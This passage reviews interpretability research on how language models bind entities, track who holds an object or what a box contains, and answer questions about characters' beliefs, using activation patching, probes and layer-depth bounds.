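When the list had 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from a position next to the expected one. This may help explain why the position patch often failed in Llama-7B with seven boxes.

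To describe the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the i-th candidate in the list the score

Yᵢ = p · N(i; P, σ²) + l · [i = L] + r · [i = R]

where P, L and R are the places indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and p, l and r are weights. N is a bell curve centred on P, with a width σ that changes along the list. If σ is 0.5, an immediate neighbour gets about 14% of the positional score at the centre. If σ is 2, it gets about 88%, so position can barely separate the two and the other mechanisms have to decide.

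The formula reproduced the probabilities of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that used only an exact position reached 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating all candidates as equally likely. This comparison somewhat understates how much position can explain, since a blurred position without the other two mechanisms reached between 0.69 and 0.84. These figures come from runs patched to make the mechanisms disagree. In ordinary text all three give the same answer, and when the researchers patched in signals that agreed, the model consistently followed them.

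Which mechanism helps most depends on word order. In "Tim loves tea", information can pass from "Tim" to "tea" but not back. To answer what Tim loves, the model can therefore use the lexical mechanism to find a word that carries the information "Tim". This doesn't work for the question of who loves tea, because "Tim" carries no information about tea. Instead, "tea" in the list receives a pointer to Tim, "tea" in the question retrieves that pointer, and the final token uses it to find "Tim".

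Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether this pointer already contains the answer. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word that does not occur in the original. If the vector had already contained the answer, the patch would have made the model output "cod". It did not, but the same patch one layer later did.

### Comparison with strict induction

These mechanisms are all match-and-copy attention, because each finds a position by matching and then copies from it, but they differ in what they match.

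| Mechanism | Query | Key | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict induction | Current token | Token just before | Token at the matched position |
| Positional | Order number from the question | Order number of the candidate | Candidate with that number |
| Lexical | Entity in the question | Entity linked to the candidate | Linked candidate |
| Reflexive | Pointer to the answer | The answer's own address | The answer |

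The evidence is more direct for the queries than for the keys. Patching at the names and objects in the list confirmed that they carry all three signals, but it did not separate the keys of individual heads from the rest of the activations.

The lexical mechanism is the closest to strict induction. In both, an earlier word's identity is copied to the position of a later word, so a query for the earlier word finds the later one. But strict induction links only neighbouring tokens, while the lexical mechanism links "Ann" to "pie" across the verb, even when the wording of the clauses varies. The reflexive mechanism also depends on matching identical words at one stage. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the entity in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after it, accuracy fell to 6%.

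The positional mechanism is harder to describe as induction, in either the strict or the looser sense, because it uses an entity's place in the order of mention rather than a word's identity or meaning. "Third in the list" can match a box in one text to a different box in another. A previous-token head could help spread these position numbers from word to word, and an induction head could help match repeated labels. But the two-step circuit for [A][B] ... [A] contains nothing that would number the entities.

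### From boxes to the ball

In the main experiments on the circuit, the model is given a box and has to name its contents, so it goes from container to object. Answering "Who has the ball?" means going from object to person. Dai and colleagues tested some texts about people who sell or carry things, but again asked for the object, and they list the opposite direction as untested.

Other experiments cover part of this gap. In texts such as "Carol from Italy likes hunting", Feng and Steinhardt asked which person from Italy likes a given hobby. Swapping the binding IDs changed the name the model gave as reliably as it had changed the countries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked "Which box is the medicine in?" Like the ball question, this starts from an object and asks where it now belongs.

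A model might use different mechanisms for two sentences that mean the same thing, depending on their word order. The lexical mechanism can work for "John gave the ball to Sue", but "John gave Sue the ball" would need the reflexive pointer.

The larger gap is that nothing changes in these texts. Tang and colleagues note that no one before them had examined how models larger than toy ones handle state changes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used each entity only once per list, but the ball story links the same ball first to John and then to Sue. A lexical search for "ball" would match both gifts, and a positional search would have to choose between them. Neither mechanism, as these studies describe it, includes a rule for preferring Sue.

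## Whether models update the holder or work it out when asked

A model could reach "Sue" in the ball story in two ways. It could keep a running record of the holder and change it from John to Sue as it reads the second gift. Or it could keep no such record and choose between John and Sue only when it reaches "The ball now belongs to". The answer alone doesn't show which method the model used.

The wording of a transfer affects how hard either method is. "John gave the ball to Sue" names the new holder, so a model that identifies this sentence as the latest gift can answer with one lookup, using nothing from earlier in the story. "Sue got whatever John had" doesn't specify what Sue received, so the model must first work out what John had. If John in turn "got whatever Mary had", the model must go back another step, which makes a chain of lookups.

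### How many layers a chain needs

Transformers are poorly suited to keeping a running record of the holder. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain that each new state depends on the previous one, while information within a transformer only moves up through the layers. Each updated state must therefore sit in a higher layer than the one before, until the model runs out of layers. Lower layers at later tokens also can't access a state that forms in a high layer. Mozer and colleagues contrast updating a state with looking up earlier tokens, which attention does very well.

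Looking things up also takes layers if the lookups form a chain. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, represent a story as a graph, with an arrow from each state to every later state computed directly from it. If the longest path has d arrows, they prove that a transformer needs at least

L = ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉

attention layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A chain of depth 1 needs one layer, a chain of depth 7 needs three, and a chain of depth 100 needs seven.

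The number of layers grows so slowly because the model processes all positions at the same time. Suppose Mary has the ball, John gets whatever Mary had, Sue gets whatever John had, and Tom gets whatever Sue had. In one layer, attention from Tom's sentence to Sue's can copy the information that Sue got her object from John. In the same layer, attention from John's sentence to Mary's copies "ball". In the next layer, attention from Tom's sentence to John's copies "ball", which is already stored there. Three transfers therefore take two layers, and each further layer roughly doubles the length of the chain the model can follow.

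The proof assumes that a layer can connect only states with a direct link in the graph. Fagnou and colleagues compare this to a linked list in programming, where each item contains only the address of the next. They acknowledge that a model could break the assumption by gathering information about the whole text at once and sorting it out in an MLP, but they expect this only in models far too large for their task and saw no sign of it in their experiments. Discussing a similar result by Merrill and Sabharwal, Mozer and colleagues caution that such a proof can show that a solution exists without showing that training will find it.

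The bound also depends on how one draws the graph. Fagnou and colleagues treat the contents of a box after each addition as a new state computed from the old one, so ten additions make a chain of ten. But a model asked for the contents could collect all ten additions in parallel, because none of them changes the meaning of the others. Mozer and colleagues point out that some sequences of updates can be replaced by a single function of all the inputs. This is true of stories in which the recipient of each gift is named, because the holder is the recipient of the latest gift. So a model does not need more layers for a long story about the ball than for a short one, although old gifts may still interfere.

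Fagnou and colleagues tested the bound by training small transformers from scratch. Each input had 128 numbers in 16 blocks of eight, and every number after the first block pointed to a place in the previous block. The longest chain had 15 steps, so the formula requires four layers. Accuracy was 49.9% with one layer, 77.6% with two, 90.9% with three, 98.5% with four and 100% with five. The shallower models probably did this well because the test included many shorter chains.

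The researchers also used a version of the box task with instructions like "Move the contents of Box H to Box F", which has the same structure as "Sue got whatever John had". With up to 31 operations, the formula requires five layers. A two-layer transformer listed every box's contents correctly in 58.8% of cases, and a five-layer one did so in 97.0%.

They then built an attention layer that can follow a whole chain by itself. If A is the matrix of attention weights, A² describes paths of two lookups, A³ paths of three, and so on. The new layer adds them all up:

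A + γA² + γ²A³ + ... = A(I − γA)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and γ, which they set to 0.9, gives longer paths less weight. With an ordinary layer below it to process the sentences, this layer reached 99.1%. When most instructions named the objects being moved, it scored 70.6%, compared with 84.6% for five ordinary layers. Fagnou and colleagues suspect that naming the objects makes the contents easy to track without following chains, although every model learned this version slowly, possibly because its texts were longer.

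### How trained models handle chains

The bound does not determine what models learn to do. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. In most experiments, they fine-tuned a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Each step is like the sentence "John and Sue exchange whatever they are holding", so the last sentence alone does not show who has the ball.

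The researchers considered several possible methods and worked out what each would look like inside the model. In a step-by-step method, each layer would apply one more rearrangement. In what they call the associative algorithm, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements before applying them to the objects' starting arrangement. Suppose Mary exchanges objects with John, John with Sue, Sue with Tom, and Tom with Mary. The first two exchanges together move Mary's object to Sue, and the last two move the object Sue then holds to Mary. Combining these results shows that Mary ends up with the object she started with, and the whole calculation takes two rounds instead of four.

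To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement, then restored the original activations for an opening stretch of the text, one layer at a time. If a model works step by step, the opening stretch it no longer needs should grow by one rearrangement per layer. In the trained models, this stretch grew exponentially, as expected from the associative algorithm. Probes for the final order also became accurate for exponentially longer sequences in higher layers. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step updating in any model.

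Some of the models also used a shortcut. They first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used something like the associative algorithm to choose among the rest. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Models without the shortcut were generally more accurate on long sequences, but accuracy in both groups fell steeply beyond a certain length, usually close to the length used in training.

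Training put unusual pressure on these models to track the state, because they had to predict the current order after every rearrangement. A model trained on ordinary stories rarely has to predict who has the ball after each sentence. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in natural language.

An induction circuit can learn individual relations without learning to combine them. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on hidden rankings of seven images, A to G. Each input stated the order of every neighbouring pair, such as A above B and B above C, and the model then had to give the order of one of these pairs. The ranking changed with each input, so the model could not memorise it.

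The model learned the neighbouring pairs very well, but it could not work out that B ranks above D from B being above C and C above D. It did better on pairs that included A or G, which it could get right by learning that image A always wins and image G always loses. Geerts and colleagues found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. When they removed all but two second-layer heads, one of them essential, accuracy depended on how strongly the other performed induction.

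The same kind of model learned to infer the order of distant pairs when its training included them, so the architecture was not the limit. It also did so after training on linear regression, which encourages a model to place items along a line. After the regression training, the researchers found no induction circuit, and attention was spread across many positions and heads. The induction circuit had formed because the original task only required looking up a stated pair.

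The experiment uses a ranking, which stays fixed, so it does not test how a model updates the holder of a ball that changes hands. It does show that strict induction leaves out a step when a text says "Sue got whatever John had". A match on "John" can lead to the sentence in which John got whatever Mary had, but the model then needs a second lookup starting from "Mary".

Much larger models also have far more trouble with chains than with named values. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by how a program changes its variables. A variable may keep its value, take a new one (x = 2), or change based on its own earlier value (x = x + 5) or another variable's value (x = y). A gift to a named recipient, such as Sue, resembles x = 2 because it makes her the holder regardless of who had the object before. "Sue got whatever John had" resembles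 x = y, although the benchmark's hardest tasks swap values between two variables instead of transferring them one way.

The benchmark derives all four versions of a problem from one original, so they have the same number of variables and changes in the same places. Two open models with 7 billion parameters scored about 90% when new values replaced old ones, but no better than chance when variables swapped values. Four frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna) also did well with replaced values. When variables swapped values or were updated from their own earlier values, the frontier models' accuracy collapsed once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

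One explanation is the number of steps that can change the answer. If every gift names its recipient, changing an early gift doesn't change the final holder, but in a series of swaps, changing almost any step can. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* measured this and found that the harder tasks contained many more such steps. Among models trained on swaps, problems with more of these steps were also harder.

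Chains of variables also occur in ordinary programs. Tang and colleagues study how models undo a link, and they describe this as the inverse of work by Wu, Geiger and Millière on how transformers learn variable binding in symbolic programs.

### No running record of the boxes

Tang and colleagues' experiments bear most directly on updating, because they used pretrained language models and plain English text. Their texts followed the full box task, with a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the" after the last operation. Most operations named their objects, so the model could in principle look everything up at the end.

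If the model kept a record of all the boxes as it read, its vector at the final "the" might contain the location of every object. The researchers trained one probe per object to read which of the seven boxes, if any, it was in. They trained a second set to read only whether an object was in the queried box. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for all the boxes stayed below 0.3 in accuracy on objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar difference.

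The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the probes worked, because most objects are not in the queried box and a probe can score well by predicting that an object is absent. The probes only partly recovered the box's contents. They found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and only 57% of the objects they predicted to be in the box were there.

A model might instead store each box's contents at the last sentence that changed them, where the final token could retrieve them. Tang and colleagues tested this with probes at the box number in every operation. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found 29% of the objects in the box at that moment, and only 13% of the objects they reported were actually in it. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. So a box's contents became much easier to read after the question had named the box.

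The model could still go through the operations in order across successive layers once it had the question. A box's earlier contents should then be readable in lower layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues found that both were readable in roughly the same layers in both models, which suggests that the models gather the relevant operations in parallel. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models differ from the permutation models because their texts name each object that moves, so the model has less need to work out intermediate states.

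Linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so these results don't rule out every kind of running record. The models also made many mistakes. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly the right contents in 91.3% of cases after one change to the queried box and 57.3% after seven. Without examples, CodeLlama-13B was exactly right in 12.6% of cases after one change, even when empty boxes were left out. It often named a correct object first and then went wrong, and most of the experiments on its mechanism used only cases where that first object was right. The results therefore explain the model's partial success, but they don't show how a reliable tracker would work.

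### Adding, removing and moving

For additions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", CodeLlama-13B uses a circuit with the same four groups of heads as the one that looks up a box's original contents. The circuit carries the position of "watch" to the final "the", then uses that position to attend to "watch" and copy it.

Tang and colleagues traced the circuits for original and added contents separately, then compared them. The circuits shared many heads in their last two groups but few in their first two. Yet the heads that first link an object to a box were largely interchangeable between the circuits. Both circuits also used the same directions in the residual stream to carry position. When the researchers patched only directions chosen for carrying an original object's position, the patch also transferred the added object's position.

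An addition therefore looks more like a new list entry than a change to an existing record. CodeLlama-13B's mistakes fit this description. After a single addition to a box that already held something, it usually named only the original contents or only the added ones, and it listed everything correctly in only about 19% of cases.

Removal is different because the model has to avoid an object that still appears in the text. Tang and colleagues compared the logits for the same question with and without a removal sentence. The sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text but raised the removed object's logit the least, so that object fell behind its competitors. They had expected its logit to drop. The removed object also fell behind, but by less, when it was removed from a box the question did not ask about.

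We would expect this if the model marks the object as gone without recording which box it left. Tang and colleagues call this mark, which sits at the object's name, a remove tag. The tag stays fairly stable as the list of operations grows, while the signal at the box number, which does not affect the answer, fades. The model also does not carry the tags forward. Probes applied to one sentence did little better than guessing when used to read the status of every object mentioned so far.

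There is good evidence that the tag affects the model's answer, but the researchers could not establish how it lowers an object's score. They patched the whole removal sentence to test whether it passes on the object's position, as the addition circuit does, but the expected change occurred in only about 15% of cases. The box-blind effect on rankings also appeared in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, so it does not seem to come from training on code.

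A move combines removing an object from one box with adding it to another. Given "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", CodeLlama-13B stores a remove tag at "apple" and a signal at the "1" that the apple is now in Box 1. Erasing the tag made the model list the apple in Box 0 again, and erasing the signal made it leave the apple out of Box 1.

Combining them creates a problem that the account does not fully resolve. If the tag ignores boxes, it should count against the apple in Box 1 as well as in Box 0. Since the model sometimes lists moved objects correctly in their new box, the signal at the destination must sometimes outweigh the tag. Giving someone the ball is a move of this kind, so the relative strength of the signal and the tag would matter in every sentence of the story.

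### Three tests of the remove tag

In the original task, each object exists only once, so a tag that ignores boxes makes no difference. Tang and colleagues wrote three sets of 300 texts to expose such a tag. Two are the misdirected removals and the returning objects, and the third has two objects of the same kind in different boxes. The table shows how often each model left out an object it should have listed, and how many of those failures were fixed by erasing the tag.

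| Test | CodeLlama-13B: failed | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Remove an object from one of two boxes that hold the same kind | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Remove an object, then put it in a box again | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The test with two objects of the same kind is the fairest because its correct answer is clear. If Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, removing the one in Box 0 leaves the other where it was. An instruction to remove a hat from a box that has no hat, by contrast, might confuse a human reader too. CodeLlama-13B still lost track of the second pill more than half the time, and erasing the tag repaired almost three quarters of these errors in both models. The repair rates are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever single layer worked best.

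For objects that return, the 50% repair rate in Llama-3.1-70B means very little because it is based on about three failures (1% of 300 texts).

Llama-3.1-70B has a similar tag and still makes many errors in the other two tests, yet it almost always lists an object that has come back. It must somehow give the later addition more weight than the earlier removal. It could use the order of the operations, or the addition could produce a stronger signal than the tag. A test in which the object is added first and then removed would help distinguish these explanations.

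### A ball that is given away and given back

Suppose the story becomes "Mary gave the ball to John. John gave the ball to Mary." Tang and colleagues did not test stories about gifts, so what follows extends their results from boxes to people.

The returning objects in their test are a loose match for this story. In their example, the peach leaves Box 1 and then goes into Box 0, so it returns to the scene but not to its original place. With people, this would be closer to Mary losing the ball and Sue receiving it. CodeLlama-13B's high failure rate therefore suggests that it might also have trouble with a two-step handover, but the test does not show what happens when an object goes back to its first holder.

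Whether the question asks for the object or the holder matters even more. The box task asks for an object, and the remove tag lowers the score of the tagged object's name. If the same tag appeared at "ball" each time the ball was given, it could make a model less likely to complete "Mary now has the" with "ball". But it could not help with "The ball now belongs to", because the possible answers are Mary and John, and a tag on "ball" doesn't lower the score of either name.

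To rule out John, a model would need a mark on the person who gave the ball away. Here both people would carry one, so the model would also have to record when each gave it away. The box experiments provide no evidence for such a mark. The nearest equivalent, the removal signal at the box number, had no effect on the answer.

The ball also differs from the contents of a box because it can have only one holder at a time. A model has to combine all the additions and account for removals to list what is in a box, but it can name the ball's holder from the latest gift alone, without representing that John no longer has the ball. So if a model works out the holder when asked, the simplest method is to look up the gifts of the ball and choose the most recent recipient.

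A probe at the end of "John gave the ball to Mary" could read the holder from the sentence itself, even if the model had kept no running record. It would be better to probe after a few unrelated sentences, before any question about the ball. If the probe could still read "Mary" there, and changing that signal also changed the answer, the model would be doing more than looking up the holder when asked.

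A second experiment could test whether the remove tag used for boxes also applies to gifts. After the ball returns to Mary, one could erase the tag at "ball" in both sentences and compare the effect on the two questions. If gifts work like moves between boxes, erasing the tag should make "ball" more likely after "Mary now has the" but barely affect the choice between Mary and John after "The ball now belongs to".

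## How language models answer questions about a character's beliefs

If a model works out who has the ball only when asked, it could answer a question about a character's belief in much the same way, by looking up only the events the character knows about. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how three models answer such questions about very short stories. Prakash had also led the earlier work on Llama-7B's box circuit.

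### The stories and the models

The researchers wrote a set of stories called CausalToM, where ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think. In each story, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The prompt explains that characters only know about actions they perform or can observe, and that the answer is otherwise "unknown". Bob therefore believes the bottle contains beer, but if the model is asked what he believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown". Some stories add sentences about who can observe whom.

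Activation patching needs matched pairs of prompts, which most existing belief tests do not provide. CausalToM allows such pairs because researchers can change a name, container or drink without making the rest of the story incoherent. Its stories draw on 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents.

Only three of the 15 models tested scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about observation: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Their scores ranged from 88% to 97%. Each patching experiment used 80 examples that the model answered correctly, so the results only describe how models reach correct answers.

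Each container is filled only once, so a character either has a correct belief about its contents or has none. No belief becomes outdated, unlike Mary's belief that John still has the ball.

### Source, address, pointer and payload

Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern of retrieval at several stages and named it a lookback. It has four parts:

- The source is a piece of reference information at an early token, such as a signal that marks Bob as the first character.
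- The address is a copy of the source at a later token, where the model also stores something it may need.
- The payload is the information stored beside the address.
- The pointer is another copy of the source, at the token that will retrieve the payload.

An attention head computes its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. It attends most to the token whose address matches the pointer, and copies the payload from that token. The pointer and the matching address carry copies of the same information, but they need not be identical, as long as the head's query and key matrices turn them into vectors that have a high dot product. The researchers think that copying this information into both places distinguishes a lookback from an induction head.

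A cloakroom ticket works similarly. The attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the owner the other half. The number is the source, the half on the coat is the address, the owner's half is the pointer, and the coat is the payload.

Prakash and colleagues suggest why training might produce this arrangement. A model processes the story without access to the question that follows. By storing information under an address, it can use that information for many possible questions without working out each answer in advance.

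### One story, two lookbacks

Suppose the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model has to bring "beer" to the final token, the colon. It does this in two lookbacks, both using ordering IDs.

The binding lookback identifies which drink the question is about. Bob is the first character in the story, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink. While reading the story, the model copies the ordering IDs of Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", where they form an address. The payload is the beer's own ordering ID. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model retrieves their ordering IDs and passes them to the colon token as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "beer", so attention copies the payload to the colon token. The colon token now holds the information "first drink", but not yet the word "beer".

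The answer lookback then retrieves the word itself as its payload. This time the pointer is the ordering ID just copied to the colon, which matches the same ordering ID at "beer".

A question about Bob and the cup would combine the first character with the second container. Neither drink has that address, which fits the correct answer, "unknown". In one experiment, the researchers patched the queried character's ordering ID so that the combination matched a drink's address, and the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink.

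The table shows where the patches had the predicted effects in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

| Layers | Token | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names and containers in the story | Their ordering IDs, the source of the binding lookback |
| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | Address and payload of the binding lookback |
| By 34 | Final colon | Pointer of the binding lookback |
| 34–52 | Final colon | Ordering ID of the right drink |
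| 52–56 | Final colon | The answer lookback retrieves the word |
| After 56 | Final colon | The word itself |

To test the address, the researchers reversed the order of the two story sentences in a second prompt, so that "beer" was the second drink instead of the first. They took the vector at "beer" in this prompt and inserted it at "beer" in the original run, and did the same for "coffee". When asked about Carla's cup, the model now answered "beer". Neither word had moved in the original story, so the patch must have changed what was stored with them.

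Another experiment tested whether the address and pointer come from the same source. If they do, swapping the ordering IDs at the names and containers should change both copies together, so they would still match and the answer should stay the same. Freezing the vectors at the drinks as well should leave only the pointer changed, so it would match the wrong drink. Both predictions held. Patches at layers 20 to 34 made the model give the other drink when the drinks were frozen, but this effect was weak without freezing. A simpler account, in which the model just passes Carla's name forward to the end of the text, would not predict this difference.

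### The patch that produces "beer"

The clearest evidence for the answer lookback comes from a patch at the final colon. In the original story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second. The question is about Carla's cup, so the answer is "coffee". A second story puts Carla and her cup first and changes both drinks, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers inserted the colon's vector from the second run into the original run. The model's next word depends on the information in this vector.

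| What the vector carries | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The word that answers the second question | "tea" |
| The identity of Carla and her cup | "coffee" |
| The place of the right drink in the story | "beer" |

When the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is the correct answer in neither run. Beer's only connection with the second run is that it comes first in the original story, as tea does in the second. At these layers, the vector therefore carries a pointer to the first drink, and the model takes the word from the original story. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea" in all 80 cases, because the lookback had already replaced the pointer with a word.

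If the model had copied the answer to the colon in one step, as a strict induction head would, the patch could have produced "tea" but not "beer". The position patch in Llama-7B's box circuit gave the same kind of result, but this task involves a character as well as a container.

The story has only two drinks, so a patch that just stops the model from saying "coffee" would also make "beer" the most likely answer. This explanation is less plausible for stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, because blocking the correct drink would leave two others. Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments on such stories in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the same two lookbacks.

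### When one character can see the other

If we add to the story that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his, then Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee, so "unknown" is no longer the right answer.

Prakash and colleagues propose that when a story says who can observe whom, the model uses a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The sentence with this information gets its own reference signal, which they call a visibility ID. One copy stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the question and the tokens after it as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back information about the observed character.

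To test this, they used pairs of stories that differed in whether one character could observe the other. They patched vectors from the story where the character could observe the other into the story where the character could not, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink.

| Vectors replaced | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Sentence about observation | 10–23 |
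| Question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone. The researchers say this is because one patch changes only the address and the other only the pointer, so the two no longer match and attention cannot connect them. Changing both restores the match.

The gap could also arise without a lookback. If the model moved the information from the sentence to the question gradually over several layers, patching either place alone during the transfer would capture only part of it, while patching both would capture all of it. The evidence for the visibility lookback is therefore weaker than the evidence for the answer lookback, where the patch produces a distinctive third word.

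The researchers also could not determine exactly what the payload contains when there are two characters. To narrow it down, they blocked the second visibility sentence from attending to the sentence about the observed character's action, the first visibility sentence, or both. Each block made the patch less effective, which suggests that the payload depends on information from those sentences. They speculate that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID, which the model could then use to find the drink that character poured.

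Stories with more characters might settle the question, since the payload could then point to any of several people. But none of the three models consistently answered correctly when a story had three characters and sentences about observation, so the researchers did not run patching experiments on those stories.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses texts in which belief and reality conflict. Some texts state the belief directly. If a text says that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, the model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". In other texts, the model has to infer the belief. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna painting, so Carol should think the cup is blue. If Ben paints second, Carol's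 belief is out of date in the same way as Mary's belief about the ball.

Steele and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search to find where a model stores the believed colour. The method keeps the model fixed and uses optimisation to find a few directions in its activations, which together form a subspace. It replaces the part of the activations in that subspace with the corresponding part from a prompt about another colour, and selects the directions for which this most reliably changes the answer to the other colour.

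Steele and colleagues found one subspace for stated beliefs and another for inferred beliefs, then tested each on the other kind of belief. Each subspace fully controlled the answers it was trained on, while a random subspace had no effect. In base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions, the subspaces had 74% to 97% as much effect on the other kind of belief as on their own (cross-transfer scores of 0.74 to 0.97). They conclude that stated and inferred beliefs fill one shared "value slot".

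The measured arrangement is less neat than the word "slot" may suggest. Each subspace had eight dimensions, and only about three overlapped with the other subspace. Those were only partly aligned, with cosines between 0.53 and 0.59 (1 would mean identical directions). In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions, the subspace for stated beliefs scored only 0.47 on inferred beliefs, while the subspace for inferred beliefs scored 0.89 on stated ones. OLMo-2-7B, also instruction-trained, did not show this imbalance.

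The two kinds of belief share a slot but depend on different parts of the text. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the answer switched to the other colour in 99% of 200 cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B. Adding a clause about what a character saw left the answer about a stated belief unchanged in every case for both Qwen models and in 95% of cases for Mistral-7B.

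Steele and colleagues suggest that the model infers Carol's belief through the kind of lookback Prakash and colleagues describe, then writes the result into the slot. The 99% figure shows that the inferred belief depends on what the text says Carol saw. It does not show which attention heads make the inference, and Steele and colleagues acknowledge they have not located that circuit.

Another test used 80 texts in which someone repaints an object after the text has stated a character's belief about its colour. If the character saw the repainting, GPT-4o-mini gave the new colour 91% of the time. If the character did not see it, the model kept the stated colour 84% of the time. The model thus usually updated the belief only when it should, but the test did not examine its activations.

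### Selecting belief or reality

Steele and colleagues report that a subspace trained on questions about belief kept 89% to 95% of its effect on questions about reality. This range is slightly too high, because the average for OLMo-2-7B was 87%. The transfer was also high when the texts described materials instead of colours. The effect on questions about reality should have been much smaller if the value slot marked its contents as someone's belief. The slot therefore seems to hold "blue" or "red" without determining whether the model treats it as a belief or as a fact.

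In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the vector at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. But the directions that control the colour differ from those that select between belief and reality.

The model makes this selection at the question. Steele and colleagues call the signal that does this a router, and they found it with an experiment much like the patch that produced "beer". Suppose the cup is really red but Anna believes it is blue. Models usually complete the plain question "The cup is" with "red". The researchers took a few directions from a separate prompt, in which someone believes that a different object is green, and inserted them into the final token of the plain question. The model would answer "green" if these directions carried a colour, but "blue" if they selected the character's belief.

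Given a signal from a prompt about belief, the model always answered questions about reality with the believed colour, never with the colour from that other prompt. Given a signal from a prompt about reality, it always answered questions about belief with the real colour. All the models tested, from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 families, gave the same results.

Questions about belief and questions about reality also have separate routers. When the researchers used the wrong router for a question, it had at most 28% of the right one's effect, just below the 30% limit they had set before testing the Mistral and OLMo-2 models.

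Erasing a router during an ordinary run provides evidence that the model depends on it. In OLMo-2-7B, erasing the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and erasing the reality router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Erasing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

A router resembles the pointer in a lookback, since both determine which stored value reaches the answer. But Steele and colleagues intervened on the vector at the question, not on the match between queries and keys. They say researchers would need to test that match before concluding that the router is a pointer.

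The router may not be specific to beliefs. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), studied texts in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a painting, in the past or in a hypothetical situation. A subspace that selected one of these contexts also selected the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect on the original context, average transfer scores were 0.71 to 0.89 in three models with about 3 billion parameters.

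### Recency, copying and model size

A model could answer many belief questions without tracking what anyone saw, by repeating the last colour in the text or the only colour. Steele and colleagues guarded against the first shortcut by randomising the order of the clauses and comparing accuracy between the two orders. A large difference suggests that the model relies on recency. They guarded against the second by including two colours in the texts about inferred and false beliefs, so a model choosing between them at random would be right half the time.

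In a control, a 3-billion-parameter model answered questions about what one character thinks another believes. It scored 94% when the text contained only one colour and 28% when it contained two. The second score was below chance because the model tended to give the true colour instead of the believed one.

In the stories about the two painters, accuracy jumped between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter acted last. Pythia-2.8B relied on recency, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable in either order. At 7 billion parameters, models from three families answered correctly in both orders. Only Qwen was tested at both sizes, so for the other families, differences between models other than size could also explain the improvement.

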